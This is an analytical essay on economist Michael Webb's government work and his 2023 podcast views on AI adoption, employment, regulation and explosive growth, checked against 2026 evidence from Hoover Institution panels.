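The first of these became the High Potential Individual visa, which opened on 30 May 2022, in Webb's last weeks or days in the job. It lets recent graduates of leading foreign universities come to the UK without a job offer for two years, or three if they have a doctorate. The Scale-up visa, for people joining fast-growing companies, followed in August, after he had left.

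The Home Office runs the visa system, so a Treasury adviser would have had to negotiate changes, as Webb seems to have done on student finance. His involvement is plausible because Sunak announced the new routes in a Budget, which the Treasury writes. But the only source that connects him with visas is the podcast introduction, which doesn't specify which ones he worked on.

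## What has he done and argued since leaving government?

Webb left government in June 2022, and by August 2023 he was hiring for Quantum Leap, which aims to help people gain expertise faster. In his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast he would only call it a "secret project", but he explained why he thought the country needed something like it.

He told Rodriguez and colleagues that he had been involved, "tangentially or very directly", in government strategies for AI, quantum computing, space and innovation. Nearly all these strategies began with the same problem, a shortage of people with advanced skills. He says he worked on making it easier for such people to move to the UK, but their number was limited and other countries wanted them too.

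He then asked universities to train more, and came away thinking they couldn't do it at the scale required. Many of the best AI researchers had left for companies such as DeepMind, which could pay at least ten times as much. Space was limited and academics largely ran the universities, so expanding computer science could depend on an English professor agreeing to shrink the English course. By his figures, Oxford had admitted about 300 undergraduates in English the year before and about 30 in computer science. Cambridge's course on natural language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT, had 15 places and a textbook from 2008.

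He chose these rough numbers to make a point. He wanted more people with at least a master's degree, so the number of Oxford undergraduates is only indirect evidence. The loss of teachers to industry seems a more serious problem, but Quantum Leap would also have had to solve it.

The university that he asked the government's appointments committee about in 2023 was presumably this project or an early version of it. It is less clear what became of it. *Learning Engineer*, an advert on the technology jobs site Built In, is for a London job at Quantum Leap, a company with four employees that plans to start with programmes on large language models and AI safety. Webb had also told Rodriguez and colleagues that he would start with AI and AI safety. The advert doesn't name him, but the company's name, aim and city all match the project's. Built In's company profile, *Quantum Leap*, places it in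 the United States and dates it to 2024, which is odd for an organisation already hiring in 2023. A copy of the advert from May 2026 still describes the first programmes as planned, so it doesn't show whether Quantum Leap has taught anyone.

Web searches turn up no later job for Webb, though that is weak evidence that he hasn't had one. They also turn up no newer statement of his views on AI and the economy as full as the 2023 interview. He gave that interview five months after GPT-4's release and may have changed his mind since.

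### Why he expected slow adoption

Webb thought the models of 2023 could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth" even if nobody ever trained a bigger one. But he expected companies to take a long time to make good use of them.

His main evidence was the history of electricity and computers. Economists usually date their arrival to 1894 and 1971 respectively, and each took about 30 years to reach 50% adoption. Computers and software still made up only about 2% of the US capital stock in 1990, and had reached 8% by 2000.

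The telephone company AT&T was slower still. Automatic switching dates from 1892, but the number of human operators peaked around 1920, and the last ones kept their jobs until about 1980. AT&T was a monopoly, so it could have switched whenever it liked. One reason it waited was that new equipment was expensive even for a small exchange. To simplify, suppose that converting any exchange costs as much as 20 years of one operator's wages. An exchange with 100 operators recovers the money in

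20/100 = 0.2 years,

or about ten weeks, while an exchange with one operator takes 20 years. AT&T therefore began with the cities and left remote places until last. It had also built many other procedures around its operators, who did more than connect calls.

Electricity required even larger changes. Steam-powered factories were tall, but electric motors worked best on a single large floor, so owners had to build new factories to get most of the benefit. Many sensibly waited until they had recouped the cost of the old ones.

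Webb saw similar reasons to wait with AI. If a system is expensive to install and improves every year, a company may do better to let its competitors make the early mistakes. Large companies also have reputations to protect. An error rate of 0.1% may not bother one person writing emails, but a bank with millions of customers will certainly make such errors and be held responsible for them.

He also gave several reasons why language models might spread faster than earlier technologies. Early personal computers had few uses until people wrote programs for them, whereas GPT-4 could do many things on the day it came out. OpenAI had already paid for the training, so a single person could benefit without buying equipment on the scale of a telephone exchange. Language models can also write the code that connects them to older systems. Webb mentioned an Australian bank that had spent more than a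 billion dollars replacing its old software, and thought AI could make such projects much cheaper, which would speed up the adoption of other technologies too.

He thought the biggest gains would come from redesigning organisations. When he was in government, he asked how much AI research it was funding, and getting a rough answer took three months because nobody had labelled the grants. A language model could read every application and answer almost immediately, which would also make it harder for middle managers to hide bad news.

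### Individuals have been faster than firms

The 30-year pattern already looks like a poor guide to how quickly individuals take up AI. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users about two months after its launch in November 2022, far more than electricity or computers had so early. But it was free and ran on devices people already owned, and many users may only have tried it out.

It is harder to tell how far companies have changed. The Hoover Institution (2026), a policy research centre at Stanford, held two panels on AI and work in March 2026. The speakers complained that up-to-date information on workplace adoption was scarce and contradictory, and that nobody knew how quickly firms would restructure jobs. One speaker, Webb's old boss Rishi Sunak, now predicts that AI will have twice the impact of the Industrial Revolution in half the time, which he called a conservative estimate.

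Companies don't always have to reorganise before they benefit from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, told the Hoover audience about a call centre where productivity rose by an average of 14% within a few months of workers getting an AI assistant that suggested how to reply to customers. The weakest workers gained most. Webb had cited the same study in 2023, and thought the best workers gained little because there is a limit to how well anyone can resolve a complaint. Brynjolfsson still expected such gains to take "a while" to spread through the economy. So Webb may well be right about redesigning firms, but he underestimated, or at least didn't emphasise, how much people could do with AI before that happened.

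### Can automation create jobs?

Webb argued that automation needn't reduce employment, even in the industry it changes. He gave the example of cash machines, which reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more and employed more staff in total.

This depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, which economists call the elasticity of demand. Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by *A*, prices fall in the same proportion, and the elasticity is *ε*. Customers then buy *A*^*ε* times as much, and employment changes by a factor of

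*A*^*ε* / *A* = *A*^(*ε* − 1).

If output per worker doubles, employment rises by about 40% when the elasticity of demand is 1.5 and falls by about 30% when it is 0.5. Webb thought that a company whose salespeople became five times as productive would keep them and sell more, while a care home that wanted to cut costs might dismiss half its nurses.

Call centres look more like the care home, because people don't complain more when complaints become cheaper to answer. If the number of calls stays the same, a 14% rise in productivity means the centre needs about 12% fewer workers. The tool can help inexperienced workers do their jobs better while reducing the number of those jobs.

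The cash-machine example also has a problem, because teller jobs did eventually decline as customers moved to banking online and on their phones. Cash machines left tellers with plenty to do, but later technology took over more of the remaining work and made branches less necessary. Language models may go through both stages much faster.

Webb also argued that savings from automation could create demand for other work across the economy. If automation cut a household's monthly food bill from £400 to £50, it could spend the other £350 on restaurants, therapy or something else that needs people. About 90% of American jobs were on farms in 1790 and fewer than 2% are now, but the decline didn't leave most Americans unemployed. He expected people to still want human carers, teachers and musicians even if machines could do 90% of cognitive tasks. He also expected them to take some of their gains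 as shorter working hours.

The farm comparison is more reassuring about where an economy can end up than about the transition. Farm employment took more than 150 years to fall that far, so most of the change could happen between generations. Webb acknowledged that speed was "really important". His forecast for jobs therefore depends heavily on his forecast for adoption, and it would be much less reassuring if adoption were faster than he expects.

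So far there are signs that AI is both destroying and creating jobs. LinkedIn's chief economist, Karin Kimbrough, told the Hoover audience that AI had led to about 1.3 million new job postings, but that hiring had almost stopped in some occupations, such as medical transcription and copywriting. Postings may go unfilled, and the new jobs may not suit a former copywriter.

Webb didn't claim that workers would share the gains from the start, and cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who found that in the British Industrial Revolution the owners of capital gained first and wages caught up only later. Equitable Growth's *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work* (2026) warns that workers might not share in AI's gains without deliberate policy. Labour's share of US income is lower than in 2000, but most of that fall came before language models, so it is weak evidence about AI. Peter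 McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, urged the Hoover audience to have a plan ready in case labour's share falls quickly while unemployment jumps.

### Who loses when firms stop hiring

When a workforce does shrink, Webb expected most of it to happen through natural attrition, which he called "natural wastage". He said that half of McDonald's workers leave within six months, so if it automated its restaurants it could simply stop hiring and have no employees within a year. That is a little too quick. If half of those remaining leave every six months, a quarter are still there after one year and a sixteenth after two. In a firm that loses only 10% of its staff a year, it takes

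ln(0.5)/ln(0.9) ≈ 6.6 years

for the workforce to halve. Attrition can therefore replace redundancies in fast food much more easily than in a stable office job, unless the automation is slow.

Webb had seen the pattern in his own work on British manufacturing. Between 1990 and 2010, total employment in the sector collapsed. The number of 25-year-olds working in it fell by about 90% while the number of 55-year-olds rose, though he was quoting from memory and warned that the figures might be slightly off. Older workers kept the jobs they were good at and young people went into other fields, which he thought was roughly what a sensible planner would have arranged.

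Choosing a different field works well for young people only if other fields are hiring. Brynjolfsson told the Hoover audience about a second study, which used payroll data and found that employment was falling among workers in their early to mid-twenties in jobs highly exposed to AI, such as software engineering and remote customer service. The decline had continued to grow since 2025. In 1995, someone who would otherwise have worked in a factory could look for an office job, but AI may affect many kinds of office work at the same time. Firms that hire few beginners may also run short of experienced workers later.

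Whether AI caused the fall is less certain. Technology firms hired heavily in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose, which could explain part of the decline in software jobs. That explanation is weaker for customer service, and for the medical transcribers and copywriters in Kimbrough's data. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín detected no change in employment, but they found that starting wages fell, which also suggests that much of the harm falls on newcomers.

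Webb was most worried about older workers in towns with one large employer. If that employer closes or automates, their houses lose value just when they need to sell and move. People who lose their jobs in a big plant closure usually find other work, but he said they often take a lasting pay cut of about 25%. He hoped language models would do less of this damage because cognitive work tends to be in cities, though he hadn't studied the question carefully.

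Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, was less hopeful at Hoover. She recalled that three or four million Americans had lost manufacturing jobs in the 1990s and 2000s, many of them in a few states, and doubted that the country could cope with a similar shock from AI. The evidence so far supports Webb's predictions about places more than his predictions about which workers would suffer most. He thought a young person in a city would be "kind of fine", but the 2026 data are most worrying for young people looking for office work.

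### Professions that can say no

Some of the well-paid jobs that Webb had found most exposed to AI are also among the most heavily regulated. He still thought, as he had in 2015, that doctors and lawyers might keep machines out. He pointed out that British doctors resisted video consultations for years, until COVID left them with little choice. He also doubted that a government could make teachers use AI in their classrooms. He argued that faster technology wouldn't change this, because "you can always pass a bill to say no".

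He thought resistance to AI could be justified but could also backfire. If students avoid medicine because they expect AI to replace doctors, and doctors then succeed in keeping AI out, patients end up with fewer doctors and no AI.

A professional body can decide who may sign a prescription or appear in court, but it can't easily stop a patient from asking a chatbot about a rash, or a small business from drafting its own contract. If enough people do this, demand for professionals could fall even if the rules don't change. The rules also protect licensed members better than the people who work for them. Kimbrough said hiring had stalled for legal assistants, among other occupations.

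Regulating AI companies could slow adoption by raising prices. In 2023 Webb saw only two or three serious suppliers and thought real competition needed about ten. He worried that safety rules might keep out small newcomers as well as dangerous new models. If that happened, he expected governments to treat AI companies like water companies and cap their prices. He suggested a cap that falls by half every year, with the company keeping whatever it saves by cutting costs faster. This would reward companies for making AI cheaper, but it might discourage spending on safety, which doesn't lower costs.

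### Why he doubted explosive growth

Tom Davidson, an earlier guest on the podcast, had argued that AI could make economic growth explosive by automating research. Better AI would produce more ideas, including ideas for improving AI, so growth would keep accelerating. Webb, who had co-written the paper on ideas getting harder to find, agreed that language models made ideas much easier to find. He expected larger effects than most economists did, and thought the world would be "quite unrecognisable" within decades. But he thought growth was unlikely to reach 30% a year and stay there.

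He objected that inventions have to be adopted before they raise output, and people get in the way of adoption. Rodriguez suggested that this would only delay the explosion, since reluctant workers eventually retire. Webb replied that by then there would be new inventions and new people resisting them.

That reply doesn't quite work. Suppose ideas grow at rate *g* and each takes *T* years to reach the economy. Output is then

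*Y*(*t*) = e^(*g*(*t* − *T*)),

which is lower than it would be with instant adoption but still grows at rate *g*. A constant delay postpones fast growth without preventing it. To keep growth down permanently, the delay has to get longer as inventions arrive faster, or there has to be a limit on how much change the economy can absorb each year.

Webb made this better argument elsewhere in the interview. He said that companies can't all find the money to re-equip at once, and that people still need food and flights in the meantime. He compared it to replacing the planks of a boat at sea. A supporter of Davidson could answer that new companies built around AI have no old equipment to replace. They would still need capital, customers and often a licence, so the limit wouldn't disappear, but it might be much looser than Webb had in mind.

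Research has its own bottlenecks. A new drug, for example, has to go through human trials that take years, however quickly AI suggests the molecule. This supports Webb's general point, although the delay comes before the invention is ready rather than after.

Explosive growth has not yet appeared in the economic statistics. In March 2026 Brynjolfsson still spoke of much higher productivity as being in the future. Output per hour in US businesses has grown by about 2.1% a year on average since the late 1940s. At that rate it doubles in about 33 years, while an economy growing by 30% a year doubles in less than three. Faster GDP growth alone wouldn't show that AI had raised productivity, because building data centres adds to GDP before anyone uses them.

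Webb called economic statistics a "rear-view mirror" and expected a big change to appear in many other places first, so he would probably not count the absence of explosive growth as a victory. Such statistics can show that explosive growth hasn't started, but they are rather poor evidence about whether it will.

### Misuse and safety

Webb's optimism was limited to the economy. He set aside war, pandemics and the possibility of AI taking over, and said he was "probably quite pessimistic" about the survival of democracy and the risk of a war between the US and China. He also called AI's safety problems "incredibly serious and important".

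His reasons for expecting slow adoption mostly don't apply to misuse. A criminal can use AI without anyone's agreement, whereas a hospital has to persuade its doctors, lawyers and insurers before it changes how it works. Webb therefore worried more about regulation keeping up with dangerous capabilities than with ordinary commercial uses.

He thought governments could act very quickly if they were frightened enough. He said the US had once classified nuclear research almost overnight and could do the same to AI. But he compared asking for drastic action to waving a red rag at a bull, which might charge in the wrong direction. He thought badly designed rules could do a lot of harm, and he suspected that secrecy had held back nuclear energy.

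The nuclear comparison probably makes control look easier than it would be. A bomb needs rare material that governments can guard, while anyone who has downloaded an AI model can copy it. A US government order could shut down research at American companies, but it couldn't recall those copies or bind laboratories in other countries.
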